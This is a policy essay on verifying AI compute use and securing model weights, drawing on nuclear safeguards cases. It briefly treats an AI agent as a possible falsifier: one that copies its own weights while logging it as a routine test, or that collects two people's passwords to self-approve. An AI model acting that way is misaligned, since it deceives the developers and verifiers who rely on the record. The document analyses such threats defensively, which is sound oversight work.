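Snapshots would have been of little use as a security log, because they show that a chip held part of a model but not who copied the model or where it went. Shavit wrote that anyone could copy an illegally trained model undetected once it existed, and left that problem to others.

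In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed a design for both internal security and outside verification. They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that handles everything going in and out. The second processor would issue signed "receipts" for the chip's work, which other processors could add up.

For job 88213, each of the 4,096 chips would sign a receipt for about 9.5 × 10^19 FLOP, and the receipts would total 3.9 × 10^23. The verifier might see only a summary, such as a signed statement that the job used less than 10^24 FLOP. Receipts for every job, together with signed records of idle time, would also provide the figures for compute accounting.

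The processors could also log which other chips had received a model's weights, and encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could decrypt them. A developer would want this because a stolen copy would be unreadable on any other chip. A verifier could use the transfer log to confirm that the model had never left the approved chips. Of the three designs, this comes closest to a joint record of compute use and weight access.

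It is also the hardest to build. Petrie and colleagues say that reaching a very high standard of physical security and developing the checks could take several years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a substantial but narrowing gap between today's attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running, and a version that could withstand attack by a state with physical access to the chip.

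Cankaya wants researchers to give much lower priority to chips that two rival states could both trust. The disagreement is mainly about treaties. Within one country, a developer and a regulator might both accept a chip that neither Washington nor Beijing would accept from the other. In that case, receipts would be more attractive than taps.

### Cost and readiness

Cankaya estimates that taps at the boundary would add less than 0.01 percent to the cost of a data centre, while taps on the internal traffic would add 0.2 to 1.5 percent. For a $5 billion data centre, that is under $500,000 for the boundary taps and $10 million to $75 million for the internal taps. These figures don't include the trusted cluster or the guards.

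Much of the hardware already exists. The German stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic in Frankfurt, under rules that require timestamped evidence for audits. But nobody has yet tested the complete boundary device. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. They cite similar devices that have reached that speed, and expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

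The harder cases are further from being solved. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that a recent blueprint for verifying frontier training still lists taps that can keep up with the fastest links as an open problem. It also reports no known published design for committing to the numbers that AI chips exchange over the network when working together.

According to MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, the engineering firm Amodo has built prototype hardware that limits the data flowing in and out of a small group of chips, much like the slow links that Scher and Thiergart suggested. In its own experiments, MIRI found that such limits can separate training from inference.

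There are few places to test the rest. Lucid Computing's *ai infra field guide* describes a site where researchers can test power, network and physical checks, but the site has no large GPU jobs to monitor. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* proposes a more demanding test, in which an independent team would attack a verification system installed on a working cluster. The host institute would write the test plan without showing it to the company in advance, and the results would be public even if the system failed.

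The most ambitious plan, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, is for a consortium of government and industry to build a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could fully verify, probably after a series of smaller pilots. American intelligence agencies would try to defeat the checks. Teams would first compete on clusters of less than a megawatt. They would sign mock agreements and could win prizes for breaking them undetected or for proving that another team had cheated.

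IFP says that, even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on AI verification technology. A good cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. IFP also recommends a government facility to prototype protections against model-weight theft, but lists it as a separate project.

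## Who gains from a false or missing entry

The three positions first part over who might falsify the record. Anyone who would audit the developer's own log has to assume that the developer mostly wants it to be accurate. The plans for separate instruments assume that the developer may be lying, perhaps on its government's orders. Split custody suits two sides that each suspect the other. Which assumption is right depends on the liar:

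| Falsifier | Possible lie | Whom it would deceive | Who would still want a true record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside thief | Deletes the entries for a copied model | The developer, and any verifier who relies on its log | The developer and the verifier |
| Insider | Charges a private job to another team | The developer and the verifier | The company's leaders, the team that paid for the job, the verifier |
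| AI agent with system access | Logs a copy of its own weights as a routine test | The developer and the verifier | The developer and the verifier |
| Company leaders | Relabel capabilities work as safety research | The regulator, and perhaps their own board | The regulator, directors who could be liable, staff who object |
| Government acting with its companies | Leaves a data centre out of its declaration | Treaty partners | Treaty partners, and any staff willing to defy their government |

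A thief, an insider or a rogue agent harms the developer, so the developer has reason to pay for an accurate log and guard it. If the developer's leaders are breaking a rule, that protection works against the verifier, because the security team reports to those leaders. The access that lets the team correct mistakes in the log would also let it insert false entries.

A single incident can give a developer reasons both to keep an accurate record and to hide it. If someone stole larch-0.8, the security team would want every detail of the theft on record, but the chief executive might prefer to keep that record from regulators and investors.

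A verifier from a rival state could lie too, by exaggerating a small discrepancy. An honest developer therefore also benefits from a record it can't alter, because it could show the record to third parties and they would have some reason to believe it.

### What a tamper-evident log proves

In an append-only log, programs can add entries but can't change or delete them. One way to build such a log is to let each entry's fingerprint cover the previous fingerprint as well. This is a fictional extract, with shortened fingerprints:

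```
entry   event                             covers               fingerprint
5001    agent eval-19 reads larch-0.8     5001                 7c1e
5002    agent eval-19 copies larch-0.8    5002 and 7c1e        e09b
5003    server 12 reads larch-0.8         5003 and e09b        41d8
```

If someone removes entry 5002, the fingerprint of entry 5003 no longer matches. A person who controls the whole file could recalculate all the later fingerprints, so someone else has to hold a recent fingerprint, as the verifier does with hash commitments.

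Companies usually combine such a log with separation of duties, as nuclear plants do, and with two-person approval for sensitive actions. Both make it harder for anyone to tamper with the log alone, but a chief executive can give orders to everyone involved, and an AI agent that has collected two people's passwords can supply both approvals.

Like a hash commitment, these measures don't correct a label that was false from the start. Ticket 5520 shows that two accounts approved eval-19's copy of the model, but not that either approver read the request.

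The fingerprints also can't show that every event has an entry. Someone who stops the logging program for ten minutes leaves the chain unbroken. If the program normally added an entry every minute, even when nothing happened, the missing entries would reveal the gap but not what happened during it. A server that never ran the program would leave no gap. For chip use, compute accounting might reveal the missing work.

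### Copied measurements at Sellafield

Some workers at a British nuclear fuel plant entered false measurements in its inspection records. British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), a state-owned company, made pellets of plutonium and uranium oxide in the small plant at Sellafield. POST's *Mixed Oxide Nuclear Fuel (MOX)*, a briefing from the British Parliament's science office, describes how the plant checked the pellets. A laser measured the diameter of every pellet, and the plant rejected any of the wrong size. Customers wanted an extra check, so workers were supposed to measure about 5 percent of the remaining pellets by hand and type the results into a spreadsheet. Some of them copied figures from earlier spreadsheets instead.

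On August 20, 1999, a member of the quality control team noticed that the figures for successive batches looked alike. Plant managers heard about it on August 25, and a worker confessed on September 3. Four of the plant's five shifts had been involved to some extent. BNFL notified the nuclear inspectorate on September 10, the day *The Independent* told the company it planned to publish the story.

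At first, the workers deceived their own employer. After the managers found out, the regulator and the customers still did not know for another 16 days. The managers may simply have wanted to finish their own inquiry first. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, initially reported that the problem didn't affect the fuel on its way to Japan. By mid-December, the inspectorate had linked suspect data to four of the eight fuel assemblies in Japan.

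The inspectorate couldn't establish a motive. In the passages that Nuclear Engineering International quotes, it lists tedious work, a badly designed plant and an easily manipulated computer system as contributory factors. Green Action, a Japanese campaign group that had gone to court to stop a power company from using the fuel, argues in its *Critique of NII Report on British Nuclear Fuels MOX Fuel Quality Control* (2000) that the plant couldn't make pellets to its customers' original specifications. If so, the company also stood to gain from careless checks.

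The critique also describes how hard it was to find all the copying. The inspectorate's statistical test missed a batch in which someone had copied a large block of figures to a different place in another spreadsheet. The Japanese customer, Kansai Electric, compared hand measurements with laser readings for the same batches and picked out 16 in which the two differed especially widely.

Kansai Electric could check the pellet data that shift workers at Sellafield had typed because a laser had separately recorded the same pellets. A power meter could provide a similar check on an AI developer's job log. Someone at the developer would still have to compare the two records before anything went wrong, whereas Kansai Electric compared the Sellafield records only after the scandal broke.

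### North Korea's first declaration

BNFL owned both the laser and the spreadsheets, and a determined company could have falsified the data from both. In North Korea, inspectors found physical evidence that the government hadn't known it needed to hide.

On May 4, 1992, North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material. Officials said they had separated about 100 grams of plutonium from a few damaged fuel rods, in a single operation in 1990. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) explains how the agency's samples contradicted this, pointing to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Inspectors had wiped the insides of the sealed cabinets where staff handled freshly purified plutonium. One form of the metal, plutonium-241, slowly turns into americium-241. Purification removes the americium, so the amount in a sample indicates how long ago the plutonium was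 purified. About 5 percent of the plutonium-241 decays within one year, 9 percent within two and 14 percent within three.

The agency also compared the plutonium with the waste the operation had supposedly left behind. If both had come from the same fuel rods, they should have contained the same proportion of plutonium-240, but they didn't. North Korea replied that older waste from an experiment in 1975 had mixed with the new waste. Some American and IAEA officials thought North Korea's account could explain a few of the discrepancies, but not all of them, particularly not the measurements from the cabinets.

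In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a transcript published by the US national laboratory PNNL, former IAEA staff recall that North Korea allowed these samples voluntarily. The agency had only recently gained access to the technique, through its work in Iraq, and the North Koreans didn't know how much it could reveal. A state that signs an AI agreement will probably study the verifier's methods more carefully.

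The samples suggested that North Korea's declaration was incomplete, and American satellite images suggested where to look for what was missing. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) says the images showed two undeclared structures, apparently waste stores, which North Korea had disguised with trees and other camouflage. Inspectors had already visited one of them and seen what looked like a one-storey building. When they asked to see the level below ground, North Korea refused, saying the site was military. It also objected to the agency's use of information from a third party.

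The IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its agreement with the agency on April 1, 1993. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) leaves open whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Albright thought North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or two weapons. In 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor so hastily that inspectors lost their best chance to reconstruct what had happened.

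Inspectors could therefore show that the declaration was false, but not what the true figure was. An AI verifier might likewise find that a site's power use didn't match its job log without learning what the chips had been training. The verifier would also have less time to collect evidence. The cabinets at the plutonium plant still held traces of work done three years earlier, but a chip keeps no comparable trace of a job once it has moved on to another, so the verifier's instruments have to be in place when the work happens.

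Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failures of the stronger nuclear inspections under the Additional Protocol, but also few known attempts to test them. Inspectors still rely on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, and a company's security team or an ordinary auditor may not receive such tips.

### Staff who might talk

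At Sellafield, the crucial tip came from inside the plant. According to Hansard (2001), the record of the British Parliament, the quality control worker who discovered the copying worked for BNFL through an employment agency. News of the copying then leaked to *The Independent* before the company reported it to the inspectorate.

The case is only moderately encouraging for whistleblower programmes. One worker admitted knowing about the falsification, and others probably knew too, since four shifts were involved. Yet according to Green Action, even the inspectorate traced the falsification back to 1996, about three years before it came out.

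Big AI projects can involve hundreds of people or more. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. If 287 people knew of a violation and each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent (1 − 0.99^287). If the leaders confined the secret to 20 people, the chance would fall to 18 percent. It would probably be lower in practice, because the leaders would choose those 20 for their loyalty.

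How many people have to know about a violation depends on what it is. An undeclared job on known chips involves the researchers who run it, the officials who order it and perhaps the staff who manage the cluster. A hidden data centre also needs builders, suppliers and purchasing staff.

Baker and colleagues propose that the developer regularly send relevant staff to a building that the verifier guards. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the developer couldn't tell who had reported something. Staff could also check the developer's declarations about their own work. Researcher 0417, for instance, might look up job 88213 and find it falsely listed as testing. A representative of each side would supervise the computer used for the check, but neither could see the screen. The verifier could therefore learn that the entry was false without reading the rest of the declaration.

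Interviews may also catch people who don't intend to reveal anything. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them. Scher and Thiergart rate both interviews and whistleblower programmes as feasible within a year. They want interviews to be held on neutral ground and reporting channels to be able to withstand intense state surveillance.

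A potential whistleblower also needs legal protection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would protect people who report falsified declarations in good faith and cancel contract terms that forbid such reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats whether protection should extend to contractors as a central question. The case of the agency worker at Sellafield suggests that it should.

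Rewards might persuade more people to come forward. An American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines their tips help to secure. Baker and colleagues recognise that money could also attract false accusations, and suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms the report.

An accurate log can make whistleblowing more dangerous. An employee who opens another team's job records to check a suspicion may look just like a spy collecting material to sell. The security team needs to notice the spy, but a dishonest executive could use the same entry to find the whistleblower. Baker and colleagues would make the two easier to tell apart by letting staff describe a violation to the verifier but not take out models, data or code.

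If AI agents replace many of the staff who might report violations, the agents could report them instead. Baker and colleagues mention the possibility of requiring AIs that work as engineers to report violations and refuse to help with them. A developer could train that behaviour out of the agents, but the people who did the training would know about the deception and could report it.

### Reasons to write less down

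A company that worries about what its log might be used to prove can keep less of it. It could stop recording which program read the weights, or delete entries after 30 days instead of a year. Neither change would require a false entry, and the company could explain either as a way to save on storage. But its security team would lose the same evidence as outside verifiers, so the record could end up serving both badly.

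The closest evidence comes from companies that have had data breaches. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. American law can keep an investigator's findings confidential if a lawyer commissioned them to give legal advice or prepare for a lawsuit. Companies therefore often put lawyers in charge after a breach. The lawyers frequently tell investigators not to recommend improvements, and increasingly tell them not to write a final report. The lawyers also often refuse to give regulators, insurers or the police anything in writing.

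The same caution affects checks that companies make before any breach. FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* quotes the study's finding that lawyers explicitly tried to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring weaknesses. Courts have also made confidentiality less certain. *Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025) reports two lawyers' advice, after four court cases between 2020 and 2023, to assume that communications with investigators won't be confidential. That could give companies more reason to avoid writing things down.

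This is good evidence that fear of lawsuits changes what people write, but weaker evidence about automatic logs. A developer needs a scheduler to run a large cluster, and it needs much of the scheduler's data for planning. It can more freely choose how much detail to record in the weight-access log and how long to keep it.

One remedy is to bar the use of reports against the people who make them. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but the scheme doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

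Protecting a record from use as evidence is harder to justify for an AI developer's log, because the log may be the only proof that the company broke a rule. If a verifier could read the entry for job 88213 but never act on it, executives could exceed a training cap and record it accurately without the entry being used against them. Keeping records confidential can also prevent outsiders from checking an official inquiry. When campaigners asked the British inspectorate for the Sellafield data, it replied that the law barred it from releasing information its inspectors had obtained. The campaigners therefore couldn't repeat the statistical analysis that had missed a falsified batch.

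For data breaches, Schwarcz and colleagues suggest keeping material from an investigation confidential, whether or not a lawyer was involved, but requiring companies to disclose specific evidence and analysis. An AI regulator could adapt this by requiring developers to log every job and every copy of the weights and to keep the entries for a fixed period. It could use those entries as evidence, while the security team's notes on its own mistakes stayed confidential. The regulator could then penalise a developer for a missing entry without proving what it would have contained.

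## What the record would reveal, and to whom

A developer that logs every job and every copy of its weights also records much of what rivals and thieves would like to know. The three positions differ on how much of this an outsider should see. An auditor of the developer's own log would read nearly all of it. A verifier with its own instruments would see power readings and perhaps network traffic. Under split custody, the verifier would hold only hashes and the results of checks.

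### What the logs give away

A rival who read the entry for job 88213 would learn that in November the developer could spare 4,096 chips for 66 hours, and that the run turned larch-0.7 into larch-0.8. From a year of such entries, the rival could work out how often the developer trains a new version and roughly when to expect the next one. The code and datasets that Dean and Larsen want in the database would reveal the research itself. Even a list of experiments that the developer started and soon dropped could save a rival from repeating them.

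Other fields would reveal information about people. Transcripts contain whatever customers typed, which might include medical records or unpublished accounts. Staff could often be identified from their team and working hours, even if the record lists them only by a number such as 0417. A foreign intelligence service would especially like to know who can approve copying the weights.

Baker and colleagues distinguish between declaring which chips a company owns and declaring what it does with them. A list of data centres has limited value to competitors. An enemy could use it to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar risk. Declaring what the chips are used for is far more sensitive, because under Baker and colleagues' plan the declaration would contain the model weights and training code.

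Readings from the chips reveal less. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that they can expose training without access to the weights, the data or the training settings. But they would still show when a large run started and stopped. Cankaya describes a demonstration in which an AI inspector used similar readings to classify models by size as well.

The weight-access log is the riskiest to share. The entry for eval-19's copy shows that larch-0.8 is in weight store 2, that test cluster E now has a copy too, and that making that copy took only two approvals. A few months of entries would show who usually gives approvals and which clusters receive the most copies. If the log also recorded alarms, a thief could look for odd transfers that hadn't set one off. The IAEA's guide *NSS No. 23-G Security of Nuclear Information* tells states to identify and secure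 sensitive information of this kind because it could help people planning a malicious act.

Giving a verifier the full security log can therefore weaken the security the log is meant to support, even if the verifier is honest, because there would be two copies and a thief could target the less protected one.

Secrecy also has a drawback, because companies learn from each other's break-ins. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports second in importance among their priorities. But a company can describe an attack and what it learned without naming its approvers or handing over the log.

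### How nuclear inspectors handle secrets

The IAEA's model inspection agreement requires the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets and to ask only for the minimum information it needs. The agency may share details with its board and with staff who need them for their work. It may publish only summaries, and only if the board decides to and the states concerned agree.

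If a state considers part of a nuclear plant's design particularly sensitive, inspectors have to study it on the state's premises. American companies can ask for similar treatment under *§ 75.13 Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, a rule of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The company has to identify the sensitive passages and explain its reasons. If the NRC agrees, it chooses a place where the IAEA can read the document but doesn't send the agency a copy. Asking to keep a document from the public is a separate request, and its approval doesn't automatically limit what goes to the IAEA. One document can therefore have three levels of access, for the regulator, the inspectors and the public.

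Visits follow a similar pattern. According to Foro Nuclear's *The work of nuclear safeguards inspectors*, teams of two to ten inspectors pass through the site's security, meet the operator and begin by reviewing records, including calibration data from the plant's instruments. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear arms control, representatives of the inspected side have accompanied inspectors continuously.

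States can also ask for a "black box", a separate balance area around a commercially sensitive part of a plant. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat explain that inspectors normally stay out of it during routine inspections. This can work for uranium because inspectors can compare what goes in with what comes out. It would work badly for compute, because a verifier could measure how many chip-hours a secret project consumed, but no output would show whether they were used for permitted work.

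The IAEA's promises of confidentiality don't satisfy everyone. IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026) relays Iran's allegation that saboteurs used information leaked from the agency against sites it had inspected. Iran has an interest in making this claim, and the allegation alone is weak evidence of a leak. But it shows how a state can cite fear of leaks as a reason to resist inspection.

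Even a real leak of nuclear accounts would have limited consequences. Someone who stole the fictional plant's report would learn that the plant held 104.7 kg of plutonium, but would still have to get past the guards to take any. In AI, the evidence can include the asset itself. To replay job 88213, a verifier's computer needs larch-0.7, the code and the training data, and anyone who copied those files would have much of what a thief wants.

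Warhead inspections are a closer parallel, because the measurements themselves could reveal a secret design. Cankaya cites CIVET, a system that reads the radiation from a warhead, analyses it on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and shows the inspectors only whether the warhead passed. An AI verifier could also receive only a pass or fail result. But replaying part of a training run takes powerful, complicated chips, which are much harder to inspect than a radiation detector.

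### Showing the verifier less

The simplest protection is to report totals instead of entries, as in the public compute disclosures that Lifland proposes. Totals hide individual experiments and staff, but frequent reports can still reveal a developer's schedule. If the share of a developer's computing power used for training jumped from 20 to 60 percent in two weeks, its competitors could guess that a major run had begun. Quarterly totals would make the date harder to infer, but a verifier who relied on them would also notice a violation later.

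Reading the log on site prevents the verifier from building up a second copy. This arrangement protects weights much better than ideas, because nobody can memorise 1.9 terabytes, but an inspector can easily remember that a certain kind of training data turned out to be useless. An inspector who takes nothing away also has little to show a third party if the developer disputes the findings.

With a trusted cluster, a computer reads the record. In the arrangement Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies, guards and runs the machines, so it can trust the results. The developer controls the space around them. It blocks radio signals, perhaps with a large metal cage, and checks that nobody leaves with a storage device. It also supervises the operators and lets only a small amount of information out, such as "pass" or "fail". A guard might take a bribe, but the developer already runs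 that risk in its own data centres.

The two sides may still disagree about whether the developer should see the tests in advance. The developer would like to, in case a question is a disguised attempt to extract a secret, but it could then prepare for the questions. For secure chips, Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the software lets a hidden test run the model but not read its individual weights. The same limit could apply in a trusted cluster.

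Cankaya would add a third set of machines, supplied by a third party, and release a result only if all three sets agreed. Even then, the verifier's machine could be programmed to leak one bit by giving a wrong answer, because the verifier would notice that no result was released. The parties would have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate.

Stealing a model one bit at a time would be far too slow. Larch-0.8 is about 15 trillion bits, so at a thousand faults a day it would take some 42 million years. But an encryption key is often only 256 bits long, and a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the model would need only the key. Cankaya warns that a leak of fewer than ten bits could matter. That might be enough to answer a few yes-or-no questions about a company's research.

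It also isn't clear where to put these clusters. If every data centre had one, sensitive data would never have to leave the building, but there would be many clusters to guard. A shared cluster would be easier to protect, but developers would have to send it that data. Since a cluster might fill only three server racks, Cankaya thinks it practical to guard each one far more strictly than a whole data centre.

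### Keeping customers' prompts

Replaying an answer to a customer requires the original prompt, so somebody has to keep it. Baker and colleagues point out that this could conflict with data-protection law and with customers' wishes. Some leading AI companies offer "zero data retention", which means they don't store a customer's prompts. Training data is less of a problem, because developers have their own reasons to keep it.

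A hash doesn't resolve the conflict, because the verifier can't use it to find out what the chips were doing once the developer has deleted the prompt. Dean and Larsen would let companies discard transcripts they had promised customers not to keep. That respects the promise, but a dishonest developer could list hidden work as a service to these customers and say it had deleted the transcripts.

Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the problem, and each has a weakness:

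- **Short retention.** The developer could delete prompts after a few days if the checks had found nothing wrong. The verifier would have to choose its samples quickly, and nobody could recheck old work with better software. The security team would also lose transcripts that might expose a customer who was copying the model through its answers.
- **Storage by the data's owner.** A large customer could keep its own prompts and produce them on request. The check would then depend on the customer's records and goodwill.
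- **An exemption for small customers.** The verifier could take their word for what they had used, after confirming that some of them really were small. A big lie would need a great many accomplices. But a small customer might not notice that a somewhat smaller model had answered, which would leave the developer with spare chip-hours.
- **Secure local storage.** The developer could encrypt the prompts and keep them in the customer's own country. This makes theft harder, but the data still exists.
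- **Random samples.** The developer could keep only a small share of prompts and delete the rest.

Random sampling could require the developer to keep very few prompts. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs answers about 17 billion requests a day. If the verifier wanted 3,200 of them, the developer would have to keep about one prompt in five million. But keeping even those prompts would break the developer's promise to the customers who sent them, unless their contracts allowed it.

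The verifier has to control the sampling, which is difficult. If the developer kept every request whose hash starts with certain characters, it could keep a request out of the sample by making slight changes to an image until the hash no longer qualified. Baker and colleagues think it more feasible for the verifier to pick from a list of hashes without seeing the data. As in other random checks, the developer would have to commit to its answers before the verifier picked, so it would have to hold every prompt at least briefly, including those it soon deleted.

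Storage itself is cheap. Baker and colleagues estimate that it would add on the order of 0.01 percent, or less, to the cost of running a model. They assume that a two-terabyte drive costs $90, that the developer spreads this cost over one year, and that it keeps each piece of data for a month. The model has 70 billion weights, uses all of them for every token, and runs on H100s that cost $2 an hour. Their figures work out as follows:

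```
storing 1 gigabyte of data for a month          $0.004
processing 1 gigabyte of data with the model   $20
storage as a share of processing                0.02%
```

They also assume that the chips run at full theoretical speed, which makes processing look cheaper than it is. At a more realistic 40 percent of that speed, storage would come to about 0.008 percent of the cost of processing. A model that used only a tenth as many weights for each token would be cheaper to run, which would make the share ten times higher. Keeping the data for a year instead of a month would multiply it by twelve. The calculation covers only the drives, so backups, guards and staff would cost extra. But even if the estimate were 50 times too low, storage would add only about 1 percent at full speed. The main obstacles are the promises and laws that govern whether the data can be kept at all.

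### A public report with a confidential annex

A developer can also write separate reports for different readers. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for models that companies use internally, often before releasing them. It aims for one format that would suit California's SB 53, New York's similar law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

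The reports would cover AI systems that misbehave on their own initiative and insiders who steal, misuse or sabotage a model. For each, the developer would present evidence about means, motive and opportunity. The developer could publish a summary of the evidence about AI misbehaviour, with some redactions, but would give the evidence about insiders to regulators in a confidential annex.

The annex would give roughly how many people can use each model, retrain it or read its weights. These counts would cover old but still highly capable models, and versions without the usual safety filters. The developer would describe how it vets staff, what it logs, how it looks for unusual behaviour and what breaches it has had. Delaney and colleagues compare these details to the results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a system. Companies rarely publish those results, because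 an attacker could use them.

This division roughly matches the two logs. Figures on how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI instead of people suit a public summary, while the number of people with access to the weights belongs in the annex. The match isn't perfect, because the evidence about AI misbehaviour also includes what the developer's monitoring systems look for and how often they miss something, and a human thief may have to get past some of the same systems. Delaney and colleagues add that an AI could read the report too, and suggest that developers consider this when deciding what to redact.

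A regulator would receive these reports every three months, and within 14 days if something had undermined the developer's case that its internal use was safe. The reports would contain descriptions and counts but not the underlying logs. If the annex gave a count of 40 people with access to the weights, the regulator would need to see the weight-access log to confirm it, perhaps on the developer's premises. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the reports are only useful if regulators can assess them.

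### Regulator, auditor, rival state

A domestic regulator is the easiest recipient to trust with the annex. It can have legal power to demand information, and the law can punish officials who leak it. Delaney and colleagues argue that where a regulator has the authority, a developer shouldn't withhold important safety information solely because it is confidential. But the government could learn too much. A log of prompts, for example, would show what citizens and companies had been asking. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could centralise information and power, which is one reason they would limit it to large-scale computing.

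A private auditor may have several competitors as clients. Irregular, for example, works for both leading AI companies and governments, as Gekker and colleagues disclose. Experience with many clients probably makes an auditor better at its job, but if it kept copies of their logs, a thief could learn more from the auditor than from any one developer. The auditor would therefore need security at least as good as that of its best-protected client. Reading the logs at each client's site would avoid much of this risk, though the auditor's staff would still remember what they read and might later work for a competitor.

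A promise of confidentiality is worth much less when it comes from a rival state. In Cankaya's worst case, a foreign government works with all its companies to steal the developer's weights, code and training data. Split custody is meant for this case. For site visits, the developer could insist on inspectors from varied backgrounds who would watch each other. In nuclear inspections, a state can also refuse a particular inspector.

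Even if each recipient gets a different version of the record, a rival state that received only hashes under a treaty could still try to steal the annex from the regulator or the logs from the auditor. The more detail a developer gives either of them, the more that recipient's security matters to the treaty.

The rival state also can't rely on the regulator to read the log on its behalf, because the regulator belongs to the government under inspection. The American nuclear rule partly addresses this problem by letting the IAEA examine the sensitive document wherever the regulator keeps it. To examine an AI developer's code and weights in a similar way, a rival state would need a trusted cluster.

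## Why weights cannot be counted like uranium

A rival state that examined larch-0.8 in a trusted cluster still couldn't tell whether the developer or a thief had another copy. An auditor would start from the developer's list of copies, a verifier with its own instruments would monitor the chips that could run a copy, and a boundary tap would record any copy that left over the network. A nuclear inspector can measure the uranium at the end of the year and check whether any is missing, but none of these methods allows an equivalent check for weights.

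Suppose one thief takes 8 kg of plutonium from the fictional plant and another copies larch-0.8 from test cluster E. Leaving measurement errors aside, the inventories would come out like this:

```
                           plutonium     copies of larch-0.8
stock in the accounts      105 kg        2
taken by the thief           8 kg        1
stock found afterwards      97 kg        2
gap                          8 kg        0
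```

A thief can copy model weights and leave the original in place, so the developer's inventory still balances after the theft, whereas a stolen chip leaves an empty slot in a rack. Compute accounting can even support claims that something did not happen. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an operator that uses its chips only for simulations unrelated to AI and could combine the chips' receipts into a statement that they did no AI work that month. Unlike chip-hours, copies of a model have no fixed total, so the developer can't show in the same way that it made no unrecorded copies.

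### What a weight-access log can establish

Keeping track of weights means following events: reads, copies, transfers and deletions. From a complete log, the security team could list every authorised copy of larch-0.8, where it went, which accounts opened it and who approved the transfer. The team could also hash the file in test cluster E to confirm that it is still the model that left weight store 2. If the team searched the company's storage for the same hash and found a third copy, it would know that the log had missed something.

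| Question about larch-0.8 | Evidence in the log | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the authorised copies? | The last recorded place of each one | A check that the drives are still there |
| Who has opened them? | The accounts of people, programs and agents | Proof that nobody else was using an account |
| Did anyone make an unauthorised copy? | An entry, if the copy went through a logged system | Copies made any other way |
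| Is there no other copy anywhere? | None that would settle it | A search of every drive in the world |
| Did the developer destroy a copy? | A record that someone deleted one file | Proof that nobody had copied it first |

The last two rows matter most for a treaty. If an agreement obliged the developer to destroy larch-0.8, inspectors could watch staff shred both drives, but a copy from the week before could still be on another drive. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and notes that a state might be unable to convince others that it had deleted every copy even if it had. The paper therefore recommends that, if someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, other states at least monitor the developer's inference and keep watching for weights being transferred out.

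A search by hash finds only exact copies. A thief can change the hash by training the model a little further or storing its numbers less precisely. *Membership is Ownership* (2026) proposes a test for whether one model descends from another despite such changes. The test covers diffusion models, which mostly generate images. The judge needs full access to both models and to some public models for comparison, and the owner needs a private set of data that the thief never obtained. A court could use such a test once somebody had found the suspect model, but the test doesn't help anyone find it.

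If nobody can count the copies of a model's weights, the alternative is to limit where they are kept. Scher and Thiergart argue that monitoring how a model is used only works if it covers every machine running the model. They suggest confining the weights, from training onwards, to perhaps the data centre that trained the model and a few other sites. Security at these sites would have to be extremely strong, and another party would have to be able to verify that it protects the weights even from insiders. They cite RAND's view that defences against the most capable states could take many years to build.

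Internal security and outside verification have nearly the same goal here. The developer doesn't want a competitor to have larch-0.8, and the verifier doesn't want a copy running somewhere it can't monitor. The weight-access log is evidence that nothing crossed the boundary around the weights, much like the seal on a reactor core. Inspectors who find a broken seal can measure the fuel again, but if someone left the boundary open for an hour, no later measurement could show that no copy had left.

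### The case against the nuclear model

Some critics go further and argue that the nuclear comparison misleads AI policy as a whole. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, describes the nuclear system as essentially an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something outsiders can't get without them, which for nuclear technology is plutonium and enriched uranium. According to the commentary, AI has no equivalent because knowledge can spread indefinitely, trained models are software, and companies want to sell them widely.

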